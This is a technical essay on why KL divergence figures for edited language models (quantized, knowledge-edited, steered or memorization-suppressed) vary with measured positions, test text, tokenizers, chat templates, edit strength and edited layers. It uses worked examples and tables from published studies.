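The selection comes from how the program calculates perplexity. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that dividing a text into separate windows makes the model's predictions worse, because it has less context at most positions. It recommends moving a window along the text in overlapping steps. llama.cpp keeps the separate windows but skips the positions with the least context. A comment in similar code on Rust Digger, a site that catalogues software packages, says this is done "so the model always has some context to predict the token".

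This is sensible for encyclopaedia articles, but it leaves about half of the text out of the result. It would also miss an edit that mainly affects the start of a conversation. If a 50-token prompt and the 200-token reply from the example opened a 512-token window, the harness would measure none of the reply. Changing the window length can also change the mean for the same file and the same two models, because at 2,048 tokens each measured prediction has at least 1,025 tokens of context.

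localbench measures every token of its prompts and no newly generated text. Its figure thus includes predictions of the user's own words, which a chat model never has to write in normal use. It averages over all tokens at once, so long documents count for more than short messages. Hakimi and colleagues average within each edit first, which gives every edit the same weight.

When prompts vary in length, averaging over all tokens can give a very different result from averaging within each prompt and then across prompts. For example, a test set might contain one document of 30,000 tokens, with a mean divergence of 0.05 nats, and 100 chat messages of 300 tokens each, with a mean divergence of 0.20 nats. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.125 nats, because the document makes up half of the text. Averaging within each prompt first gives 0.199 nats, because the document is only one of 101 prompts.

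### Who wrote the text

The test text can come from people, the reference model or the edited model. Teacher forcing, which gives both models the same text, works with all three.

Human-written text, such as WikiText-2 and the CounterFact prompts, is the easiest to share and reuse. The harness tests every edited model on the same contexts and does not have to generate any text. But the contexts may be ones that neither model would produce in use.

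Replies by the reference model are closer to normal use, but they rarely show new behavior that an edit introduces, such as loops, odd topics or abrupt endings. Measuring on replies by the edited model includes whatever behavior of this kind appears in them.

Suppose a reply can begin in an ordinary way or with a rare token. The mean divergence is 0.01 nats per token after an ordinary beginning and 1 nat per token after the rare token. The reference model produces the rare token once in 1,000 replies and the edited model once in 20. If all replies are the same length and the first prediction is ignored, the mean is 0.011 nats per token on the reference model's replies and 0.060 on the edited model's. Both calculations compare the same two models and use the same direction of the formula, so the means differ only because a different model wrote the text.

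Teacher forcing also prevents the figure from capturing how errors build on each other. In normal use, a model continues from its own output, so one wrong word can lead to more. Under teacher forcing, the harness replaces the wrong word with the prepared one before the next prediction.

Hakimi and colleagues showed how much the two situations can differ. Using teacher forcing, they first found 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B seemed to have memorized. They then had the model write 20 tokens on its own from the start of each passage. Only 634 of the outputs, or 9.3 per cent, came close enough to the original, and the median output matched it for just two tokens. Part of the drop comes from a stricter threshold in the second test. The experiment also compares one model with a text rather than two models with each other, but the mechanism is the same, because teacher forcing kept the model on a text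 from which it would otherwise have departed.

The same study found side effects that would be hard to see on prepared text. One version of the edit promoted the model's next-best token in place of the memorized one. In about 9 per cent of cases, the edited model then repeated a single token at least ten times within 20 tokens. The mean KL divergence was only 0.006 nats, but it was measured on random contexts from other text, so it did not reflect this repetition.

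A harness can also measure KL divergence on the edited model's own replies by generating them once, storing them and running both models over them with teacher forcing. Publishing this figure next to the one for the reference model's replies would reveal edits that do little harm on text like the reference model's but lead the edited model to write something different. Each edited model then has its own test text, so these figures are less suitable for ranking several edits.

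### Prompts that helped to shape the edit

A KL divergence is likely to be too low if the test text was also used to make the edit. ROME, for example, penalises KL divergence on "[subject] is a" prompts during the edit, so testing it on those prompts would partly measure how well the penalty worked. Liu and colleagues describe how MEMIT and related methods protect the model's responses to a sample of other text, often from Wikipedia. Testing these methods on WikiText-2 could give a lower KL divergence than testing them on conversations or code, even if none of the test articles were in that sample.

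Quantization raises the same problem. Some quantized llama.cpp versions of Llama 3 8B use an importance matrix, which records which weights matter most on a sample of text so that llama.cpp can store them more accurately. For the results in the table, the sample was 10 million tokens from WikiText, and the test text was WikiText-2.

| Format | Size | KL without the matrix | KL with the matrix | Reduction |
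|---|---|---|---|---|
| q4_K_M | 4.58 GiB | 0.0313 | 0.0282 | 10% |
| q4_K_S | 4.37 GiB | 0.0431 | 0.0320 | 26% |
| q3_K_M | 3.74 GiB | 0.1019 | 0.0844 | 17% |
| q2_K | 2.96 GiB | 0.4451 | 0.3322 | 25% |

With the matrix, q4_K_S comes within about 2 per cent of the larger q4_K_M format without it. These results cannot show whether the improvement would be as large on other kinds of text. For q2_K, a sample of only 1,000 tokens lowers the KL divergence to 0.337, achieving 96 per cent of the reduction obtained with 10 million tokens. Such a small sample cannot contain much detail about the test articles, which suggests that the matrix does more than fit particular articles. The matrix could still favour the style and vocabulary of encyclopaedias, and only a test on different text would rule that out.

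Test prompts can also influence an edit indirectly, when researchers use them to choose the settings. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 settings that all have a true mean divergence of 0.100 nats, using a prompt set so small that each measurement has a standard error of 0.010. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 0.081 on average. The laboratory would choose that setting and report 0.081, but new prompts would give about 0.100. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because every setting is tested on the same prompts and the errors are therefore positively correlated. The bias grows with the number of settings tried, which papers do not always report.

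The remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and measure the published figure on another. Hakimi and colleagues say they could not fully do this. Their 634 test passages include 240 that they used while developing the method, and they warn readers not to treat the whole set as held-out data.

Two prompts about the same subject, or two wordings of one question, should also be on the same side of the split, because an edit tuned on one will tend to do well on the other. Hakimi and colleagues took similar precautions with the sentences they used to look for side effects. They left out documents that contained any of the candidate passages and, for the tests on targeted tokens, removed every sentence that shared a run of six tokens with the passage being edited.

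## Why tokenizers and chat templates prevent direct comparison

Tokenizers from different model families split the same test text into different tokens, so each KL divergence averages a different number of predictions over a different vocabulary. Even when the tokenizer is the same, a chat template or system prompt can change the model's input.

### One vocabulary for both models

The KL formula compares P(w) with Q(w) for each token w, so w must stand for the same token in both models. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 530 is "one" with a space in front of it. Token 530 in another model family's vocabulary is probably something else, and a program that matched the two vocabularies by token number would return a meaningless figure. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle to averaging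 the predictions of several models.

Most edits leave the vocabulary alone, so the reference model and the edited model share it. Some edits add tokens, such as new words or markers. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, worked out what one extra token does before any further training. If its logit is z, it shrinks the probability of every old token by the same factor, and the KL divergence at that position is

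KL(P‖Q) = ln( 1 + exp(z) / Z ), where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the old tokens

The new token's logit, z, depends on its embedding, the vector that represents it. An embedding of all zeros gives a logit of 0, so exp(z) is 1. This barely changes the old tokens' probabilities if Z, the sum of the exponentials of their logits, is large. In GPT-2 small, however, the old logits are often so far below zero that Z is tiny and the new token takes nearly all the probability. Hewitt found divergences above 60 nats at many positions in Wikipedia text for GPT-2 small, but near zero for GPT-2 large. In a similar test with small random embeddings for "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien", GPT-2 small continued a sentence about dogs with "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn".

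If a new token's embedding is the average of the existing ones, the divergence from adding it cannot exceed ln(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of old tokens. With 50,000 old tokens, the limit is 0.00002 nats for one new token and 0.002 for a hundred. The latter is more than the 0.0014 that 8-bit quantization causes in Llama 3 8B. The *resize_token_embeddings* function in PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses the average by default, while Hugging Face's library used small random values when Hewitt wrote. Two papers could therefore describe the same step, "we added three tokens", and report very different divergences.

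A harness can separate the effect of added tokens from the rest of the divergence. If the edited model gives the added tokens a combined probability of m, the KL divergence is exactly −ln(1 − m) plus the divergence over the old tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. If m is 0.05, the first term is 0.051 nats. Reporting only the second term would hide the change in a model that writes nothing but an added token such as "Aragorn". The divergence in the reverse direction is infinite because the edited model gives some probability to tokens that the reference model cannot produce.

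These comparisons assume that both models receive the same input tokens. Once the tokenizer encodes each new name as a single token, "Aragorn told Frodo to mind Lothlorien" shrinks from 12 tokens to 6 and the positions no longer match. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* offers an exact way to convert predictions between tokenizers when one vocabulary contains the other, with fairly little computation. Linder (2025), in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, also computes a KL divergence across different tokenizations, but uses it to train the extended model rather than to measure damage to the original model's behavior.

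Some models also have padded rows, which are outputs that correspond to no token. Developers add them because some hardware runs faster when the vocabulary size is a multiple of 8, according to NVIDIA advice that a user repeats in the forum thread *How can I pad the vocab to a set multiple?* Softmax gives these rows some probability too, so a harness that keeps them and one that drops them will agree only if that probability is negligible. It is easy to remove the rows by accident. In *Issue if you try to resize position embeddings*, njbrake resized a model to match its tokenizer and found that this had shrunk the model's vocabulary. A harness comparing the resized model with the original would have two lists of different lengths.

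### Tokens and bytes as units

Suppose two edited models each have a total KL divergence of 5 nats on the same 1,000-byte text. One model's tokenizer splits the text into 200 tokens and the other's into 250, so the averages are 0.025 and 0.020 nats per token. The first average is 25 per cent higher solely because the tokenizers differ. The average per byte is 0.005 nats for both models.

A byte is the unit in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte in the usual encoding, UTF-8, and characters in many other scripts take two to four. The conversion is

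KL per byte = KL per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion for a model's loss, which is the average surprisal of the text's actual tokens. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe loss per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Their evaluation software, lm-eval, reports it.

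In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute that description. They considered untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each prediction takes more bits but the text needs fewer tokens. The two effects do not cancel out, so loss per byte varies with vocabulary size even without training. On English web text, it was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. At a vocabulary of 200,000, the loss differed by 0.88 bits per byte between two methods of building a tokenizer.

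KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares each model with its own reference, so an unedited model scores zero with any tokenizer. But the tokenizer can still change the total. Suppose the first of the next two letters in a text is either "a" or "b", and the reference model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An edit leaves those probabilities unchanged and doesn't affect the probabilities for the letter after "a", but it causes a divergence of 1 nat in those for the letter after "b".

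| What follows in the test text | One token for both letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that begins with "a" | 0.1 nats | 0 nats |
| A pair that begins with "b" | 0.1 nats | 1 nat |

The two-letter token covers both branches, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, while the one-letter tokens cover only the branch that appears in the text. If the reference model wrote the text, both tokenizers give 0.1 nats on average. In human-written text where half the pairs begin with "b", the two-letter tokenizer still gives 0.1 nats but the one-letter tokenizer gives 0.5, and dividing by the number of bytes does not remove the difference.

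*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) treats the tokenizer as part of the model and accepts per-word or per-character comparisons of loss only between models with the same tokenizer and vocabulary. For KL divergence, the per-byte average is still worth reporting because it removes the known difference in token counts, but it cannot rank models from different families when their figures are close.

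The conversion also needs a measurement at every token of the text whose bytes it counts. A figure from only the last token of a prompt has no obvious number of bytes to divide by. Context length also complicates the comparison because harnesses set it in tokens. A 512-token window holds 2,560 bytes at five bytes per token and 2,048 at four, so the model with the longer tokens has more text as context for each prediction.

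### Converting the predictions themselves

A more thorough remedy is to convert each model's next-token distribution into a distribution over the next byte or character, so that every model predicts the same units at the same places. This is difficult because many token sequences can spell the same string. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 ways to spell "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary.

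Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a given letter does not reliably give the probability that the letter comes next. Phan and colleagues give an example with a three-token vocabulary, "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer always merges two successive As into "AA", so a model trained on its output learns that the token "A" never comes before another A, even if the letter A often follows A in the text. Vieira and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2, using the proverb that begins "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 as the next token. If the prompt already ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005, because in the training text that space was nearly always part of the next token.

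The correct probability of the next character is the total probability of the text with that character added, divided by the total probability of the text so far. Each total is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the text, including those whose last token runs past its end. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences, and the one that spells "Hello, world" with the usual tokens has 98 per cent of the total probability. A harness would calculate the character probabilities for both the reference model and the edited model, then apply the KL formula to them.

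Treating token sequences that spell the same text as one outcome can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it, by the data-processing inequality. Suppose a model can write " cats" as one token or as " cat" followed by "s". The reference model gives these sequences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and an edit swaps the two. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.208 nats between token sequences but zero between texts, because the total probability of " cats" is still 0.9.

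The inequality holds for distributions over whole texts, but it does not guarantee a lower figure on a particular text. In the example with "a" and "b", the letter-by-letter total is ten times the figure for the two-letter token when the pair begins with "b".

The two teams disagree about unusual spellings, meaning token sequences that the tokenizer would not produce. Phan and colleagues set their probability to zero, arguing that such sequences never occur in training and that trained models give them very little probability. Vieira and colleagues include them. On 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, they found that counting all the spellings they could find lowered the average surprisal of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte. The inequality covers merging spellings, so it does not apply when a laboratory discards some and rescales the rest. Two laboratories that report "byte-level KL"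 would therefore have to say which method they used.

The time needed for exact summation can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues keep only a limited number of the most probable groups of token sequences. On one GPU, their program processed 36 bytes per second with Llama 3.1 8B when it kept 2 groups, and 3 bytes per second when it kept 128. A million bytes would take about 8 hours at the faster speed and almost 4 days at the slower one, for each of the two models. Increasing the number of groups from 2 to 8 cut the approximation error by three quarters, but the error fell only slowly after that. They measured this error on a different scale from KL divergence, so a laboratory would need to repeat its own measurement with more groups to see whether its KL figure changes.

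Phan and colleagues find the relevant sequences by searching backwards from the end of the text. Their method still uses a lot of memory, and the computation grows with the number of bytes per token. It also needs a probability for the first token, which the Yi models do not provide because they have no start-of-text token. For these models, they start from a space, where the tokenizer always splits the text.

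Neither team used its method to measure an edit, so the effect of conversion on published KL figures is unknown. Conversion also does not reduce the differences between the models themselves.

### One recipe on Llama 2 and Llama 3

llama.cpp's developers applied the same quantization formats to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested both on WikiText-2. The first ratio in the table divides Llama 3's mean KL divergence per token by Llama 2's. The second is an estimate of the same ratio per byte.

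| Format | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Ratio per token | Estimated ratio per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 0.00037 | 0.00136 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| q6_K | 0.0021 | 0.0055 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| q4_K_M | 0.013 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| q2_K | 0.109 | 0.445 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Llama 3 split the same text into roughly 16 per cent fewer tokens than Llama 2, an estimate based on the sizes of their saved logit files, 37 GiB and 11 GiB. Each file holds one value per vocabulary token at each measured position. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, about four times Llama 2's 32,000, but its file is only 3.4 times as large, so it must cover fewer positions. Because the published file sizes are rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere from 11 to 21 per cent.

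The difference in units thus explains only a small part of the gap. It would also have multiplied every row by the same factor, whereas the ratio per token ranges from 2.5 to 4.1. Llama 3 also changed more by another measure. After q2_K quantization, its top-ranked token stayed the same at 71.1 per cent of positions, compared with 85.6 per cent for Llama 2.

The tokenizer may contribute in other ways, for instance because Llama 3 assigns probabilities to four times as many tokens. But the models also differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect. A reader who saw only 0.013 in one paper and 0.031 in another might conclude that the second paper used a worse quantization method, when both used the same one.

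A better test could use some of the models that Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed. The developer of these models trained the same 24-layer network with 85 different tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. Quantizing all of these models with one recipe would show how much the KL divergence per byte varies with the tokenizer. This test would not isolate the tokenizer completely, because the vocabulary size also changes the number of parameters, which ranges from 0.98 billion to 1.60 billion.

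### Templates, system prompts and reasoning

The KL divergence at a position depends on all the tokens before it, and a harness often adds tokens that are not in the test text, such as those of a chat template. CounterFact+ adds a sentence to each prompt, which greatly raised the divergences of ROME and MEMIT. That sentence named the edited subject, so a chat template may have a smaller effect, but there is no reason to assume it has none.

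Suppose one harness gives the model a bare question, another wraps the question in a chat template, and both measure KL divergence at the last token of the input. After the bare question, the model predicts what would follow in ordinary text, which might be another question. The chat template ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the model predicts the start of a reply. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the guide to an open project's evaluation software, warns that base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, are sensitive to labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". It recommends neutral separators such as a line break, unless the task is explicitly a chat.

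A system prompt, the set of instructions placed before a conversation, can hide an edit's effect. If a steering vector makes replies more formal but the system prompt already includes an instruction to be formal, the original and edited models will both reply formally and the divergence between them may be small. A chat template can also insert a default system prompt or the current date automatically, so two laboratories that run the same command on different days could give their models different input.

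Many models were trained on input that begins with a start-of-text token. Some tokenizers add this token automatically and some chat templates contain it, so the input can end up with none, one or two. If the original and edited models receive the same wrong input, the KL divergence is still a valid comparison, but on text unlike their training data. If only one model receives the extra token, the harness will report a divergence even when the weights are identical.

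Models with a reasoning mode write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the mode is on, the first token of the reply may be a marker that opens the reasoning. The original and edited models both predict this marker with near certainty, so the divergence there is close to zero. When the mode is off, the first token may be part of the answer. The mode also changes the mean over the whole reply, because a long stretch of reasoning can lower the mean when divergences are larger in the answer.

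Teacher forcing can hide damage in this mode. If the reference model's stored reasoning already states the answer, the edited model can copy it, and the divergence at the answer will be low.

Within one model family, laboratories can avoid these ambiguities by comparing the final input tokens instead of template names. Across families they cannot use identical input, because each family has its own markers, with no agreed representation in bytes. Marin has an option for loss figures that would also suit KL divergence. The model receives the whole input, but only the bytes of the target text count towards the score. Each model could then receive the conversation in its own template, while the harness measured only the reply, whose bytes are the same for every family. The template would still influence the predictions, so the result would describe each model together with its usual template.

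## How the edited layers and the strength of the edit change the number

Two laboratories can apply the same method to the same model, use the same test text, measured positions and formula, and still report different KL divergences. One may have edited different layers or applied a stronger edit. Measuring the saved models again will not remove the difference, because the models themselves differ. For small edits, a simple rule predicts how the strength of the edit affects the KL divergence.

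### The square rule for small edits

Suppose an edit adds s·d(w) to the logit of each token w, where the numbers d(w) describe the pattern of the change and s is its strength. Softmax then turns the reference model's probabilities P into

Q(w) = P(w) · exp(s·d(w)) / N, where N = Σ P(v) · exp(s·d(v))

The logarithm of P(w)/Q(w) is ln N − s·d(w). Averaging it over the reference model's distribution gives the exact divergence:

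KL(P‖Q) = ln N − s · mean(d)

When s is small, ln N is close to s · mean(d) + (s²/2) · variance(d). The terms in s cancel, which leaves

KL(P‖Q) ≈ (s²/2) · variance(d)

The mean and the variance both weight each token by its probability in the reference model. Doubling the strength of a small edit quadruples the KL divergence, for example from 0.01 to 0.04 nats, and tripling the strength raises it from 0.01 to 0.09. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same leading term for the divergence from the steered model to the reference model, so the direction in which the divergence is computed makes little difference for very small edits.

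The approximation holds only for small edits. In the two-token example, with reference probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, it breaks down as an edit raises the first token's logit.

| Rise in the first token's logit | Square rule | Exact KL, reference to edited | Exact KL, edited to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
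| 4 | 0.72 | 0.297 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 2.88 | 0.695 | 0.105 |

At the top of the table, doubling the strength multiplies the divergence by 3.5. At the bottom, the factor is 2.3, and it approaches 2 as the divergence becomes proportional to the strength. When the edit is applied in the opposite direction, the divergence levels off at 0.105 nats because the edited model already gives the first token nearly all the probability.

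The square rule's value can also be far too low. If an edit raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the rule gives 0.024 nats, but the exact value is 0.69. The estimate is low because the reference model gives that token almost no probability, so the token's change gets little weight in the variance.

Many edits act on a middle layer, so their effect on the logits depends on the layers that follow. *FishBack* (2026) extends the approximation to these edits by treating the later layers as a smooth function. If the edit is small enough, the KL divergence therefore usually still grows with the square of the strength. An exception is a vector with no first-order effect on the logits. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) gives an upper limit on the KL divergence with terms in the second, third and fourth powers of the strength. For such a vector, only the fourth-power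 term remains, so doubling the strength raises the limit 16-fold.

With strong steering, a straight line may fit the KL divergence better than a quadratic curve. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) fits straight lines to the divergence at strengths of 5, 10 and 20. It uses them to find the strength at which the divergence reaches 12 nats, a level associated with failed steering in its tests. Three points per line are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

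A laboratory can test whether its edit is in the small range by halving the strength and measuring the KL divergence again. If the divergence does not fall to about a quarter, the laboratory should not use the square rule to convert figures between strengths.

### Varying MEMIT's preservation weight

In knowledge editing, the setting that controls the strength of an edit is often not proportional to the size of the change. For instance, MEMIT's λ controls how strongly existing associations are protected, so a lower value allows a stronger edit. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 1.5 million to 150, inserting 2,000 facts together each time. The table gives the resulting KL divergences in nats for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

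| λ | Llama, MCF | Llama, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, MCF | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | Qwen, MCF | Qwen, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.918 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 0.448 | 0.314 | 0.344 | 0.398 | 3.943 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 0.659 | 0.807 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 4.783 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 0.761 | 1.020 | 1.052 | 1.302 | 5.018 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 1.032 | 1.116 | 1.349 | 1.391 | 4.755 |

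On Llama, the KL divergence rises 37-fold on MCF and 22-fold on ZsRE. Two laboratories could both write "MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested on MCF", but one could report 0.127 and the other 0.431 because one set λ ten times as high.

The curve for Llama on MCF flattens at the strong end, where the last tenfold cut in λ adds only 2 per cent to the KL divergence. This follows from MEMIT's formula for the weight change. Once λ is small, the protection term has little effect and the solution is already close to the one that best fits the new facts, so reducing λ further changes little. The curve flattens less on ZsRE, where the same cut adds 36 per cent. For Qwen on ZsRE, the KL divergence falls slightly at the strong end, although the top-ranked token changes on more of the queries.

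When λ is large and the edit is weak, the formula makes the weight change roughly inversely proportional to λ. If that held exactly and the square rule also applied, a tenfold cut in λ would raise the KL divergence 100-fold. The observed rises range from 4-fold to 43-fold when λ falls from 1.5 million to 150,000. Either λ is not yet large enough for the inverse relation, or the edit already has large effects on some queries. A reader therefore cannot calculate the figure at one λ from the figure at another.

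Liu and colleagues also report MEMIT's KL divergence in a separate comparison of methods, apparently with the same standard λ of 15,000. On ZsRE, that comparison gives 0.59 rather than 0.659 for Llama, and 4.16 rather than 4.783 for Qwen. Since results within one study differ by 12 to 15 per cent, methods should not be ranked on differences of that size. The sweep also lacks success rates, so it does not show how many of the 2,000 facts the gentlest edits inserted.

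### One layer or several

ROME changes one layer, while MEMIT spreads its change over several. The spread can be uneven. With λ at 15,000 on MCF, Liu and colleagues measured how far the edit moved each layer's output on protected text. In Llama, the average change was 0.023 at layer 4 and 0.263 at layer 8, more than ten times as much.

Such measurements inside one model are a poor guide to KL divergence in another. Averaged over the edited layers, the change was about 290 times as large on GPT-2 XL (27.2) as on Llama (0.093), but the KL divergence was only 1.9 times as high.

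Steering at more layers can have the same effect as steering more strongly. If the harness adds a vector at three layers with the same coefficient, and each addition changes the logits in the same way, the total change is three times as large as with one layer. Under the square rule, the KL divergence is nine times as large. If the three changes are unrelated, their variances add, and the KL divergence is only three times as large.

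*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of the number of layers from that of total strength. When each steered layer received the same coefficient, two of the stronger layer-selection methods showed a steep rise in the perplexity of the generated text at three or more layers, mostly on one task. When the coefficient shrank as layers were added, keeping the total magnitude roughly fixed, perplexity stayed flat. The damage thus came from accumulated magnitude rather than from the number of layers as such. The perplexity scores, computed with GPT-2 medium, measure fluency and not KL divergence, but a KL comparison between one-layer and multi-layer edits also needs to keep total magnitude roughly fixed.

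### Why a layer number does not transfer

Researchers first chose layers for knowledge editing by tracing where a model stored a fact. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing did not show which layer was best to edit. For steering, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by a score computed from training activations. In multiple-choice tests, steering at the top-ranked layers achieved most of the best layer's improvement with much less computation.

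The same layer number can refer to different depths in different models. In the 2-billion-parameter model used in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), layer 24 is 92 per cent of the way through. In the paper's 9-billion-parameter model, layer 36 is 86 per cent of the way through, so layer 24 would be only about 57 per cent. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers layers 17 to 19 in two Qwen3 models but layers 46 to 48 in MiniCPM3-4B. Relative depth is a better starting point for comparing layers than layer number, but layers at the same relative depth may still have different functions.

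Even within one model, harnesses may number layers from zero or one and may add the vector before or after the numbered block, so "layer 5" can mean three different places.

| Counting | Vector added before the block | Vector added after the block |
|---|---|---|
| From zero | Between the fifth and sixth blocks | Between the sixth and seventh blocks |
| From one | Between the fourth and fifth blocks | Between the fifth and sixth blocks |

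*Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to explain activations inserted into them, avoids the ambiguity by stating that layers count from zero and that "after layer N" means the output of that block. Its results also show that a one-layer shift can matter. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting activations after layer 0 gave 1 to 11 per cent lower performance than after layer 1.

Other settings can transfer just as badly. Hakimi and colleagues ran REVS, an earlier method for suppressing memorized text, with the same settings on several models. Its mean KL divergence was 0.00008 nats on OLMo-7B and 1.06 on Llama 2 7B, about 13,000 times as much. REVS lowers a token's rank in the vocabulary to within a chosen range. Some of the ranges extended to rank 45,000, but Llama 2 has only 32,000 tokens. Scaling the ranges to the vocabulary lowered the divergence to 0.69, so the oversized ranges explain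 only part of the gap. The test contexts also differed between the two models, but on those same contexts, the KL divergences of the three versions of the team's own method rose only about 6- to 8-fold from OLMo-7B to Llama 2 7B.

### Why one coefficient has different effects at different depths

The length of the hidden state varies with depth and between models. *Look Before You Steer* reports average lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 of the smaller model. A steering vector of length 15 is therefore about 20 per cent of the average length at layer 22 but only 8 per cent at layer 24.

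*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length at each token, so a coefficient of 0.2 always adds a vector 20 per cent as long as the hidden state. The harness in *Look Before You Steer* also scales its coefficients, using the typical hidden-state length at each layer. The same coefficients therefore added vectors about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22, and steering at layer 24 made the generated text incoherent. Relative strength makes the sizes of edits comparable, but equal relative changes can still have very different effects on the output.

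Length is also a poor guide to damage at a single layer. Entesari and colleagues point out that steering vectors of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts, depending on their direction. Some methods do not add a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares additive methods with one that rotates the hidden state and two that blend it with an altered version. A rotation angle has no equivalent coefficient, so these methods have no common strength setting. Their results can still be compared by what each edit achieves.

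### Reading KL divergence with the success rate

The table gives success rates and KL divergences from Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Success, MCF | KL, MCF | Success, ZsRE | KL, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6% | 0 | 38.1% | 0 |
| WISE | 18.0% | 0.09 | 40.6% | 1.75 |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 0.43 | 92.3% | 0.59 |
| EMMET | 99.8% | 0.54 | 97.0% | 0.69 |
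| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 0.63 | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| PMET | 99.2% | 1.15 | 93.2% | 2.29 |
| RLedit | 57.8% | 5.62 | 71.0% | 3.51 |

On MCF, WISE's low KL divergence comes with so few inserted facts that it cannot be ranked fairly against MEMIT's.

With these settings on this model, EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, has a higher success rate and a lower KL divergence than AlphaEdit on both datasets. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's protection term with a restriction on the directions in which the weights may change. On GPT-2 XL, however, AlphaEdit does slightly better than EMMET on MCF, with 99.4 per cent success at 0.98 nats against EMMET's 99.3 per cent at 1.02, and has a somewhat larger advantage on ZsRE.

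EMMET inserts more facts than MEMIT but causes more divergence. This difference may come mainly from the strength of the edit. On MCF, the study's measures of side effects for EMMET are almost the same as those for MEMIT at a λ of 1,500, on both Llama and GPT-2 XL. On Llama, for example, the KL divergences are 0.54 and 0.539. The sweep does not include success rates, so it does not show whether MEMIT at that setting would also insert 99.8 per cent of the facts. If it did, the comparison would reflect the choice of λ more than the choice of method.

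Dividing KL divergence by the edit's effect gives a ratio that still depends on the strength of the edit. If the effect grows in proportion to the strength and the KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, doubling the strength doubles the ratio. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a score of this kind. A related score in the same study, for collateral change per unit of effect, rose from 0.76 to 1.71 for one group of steering features when the strength doubled from 0.5 to 1. Dividing by the effect can also change how methods rank. On MCF, WISE's KL divergence is 0.0087 nats per percentage point of added success and MEMIT's is 0.0048, the reverse of their order by KL divergence alone.

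### Comparing methods at equal success

A fairer comparison is to run each method at several strengths, measure its success rate and KL divergence at each one, and compare the KL divergences at the same success rate. The results form a curve for each method. In this invented example, two methods are tuned to reach the same three success rates.

| Success rate | KL, method A | KL, method B |
|---|---|---|
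| 80% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 98% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Method A causes less divergence than method B at success rates of 80 and 90 per cent, but more at 98 per cent. A comparison at a single success rate would miss this reversal. If one laboratory published only method A's result at 80 per cent (0.10) and another published only method B's at 98 per cent (0.35), readers might conclude that method A causes less divergence at every success rate.

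Hakimi and colleagues' results for OLMo-7B show how informative it can be to compare edits that are similarly successful. They counted a memorized passage as recoverable if any of 21 generated outputs came close to it, so a lower share of recoverable passages means a more successful edit.

| Edit | Passages still recoverable | Mean KL on random contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Setting selected neurons to zero | 86.9% | 0.00047 |
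| REVS | 32.0% | 0.00008 |
| Activation steering | 28.4% | 0.068 |
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 24.5% | 0.00043 |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 2.1% | 0.0023 |

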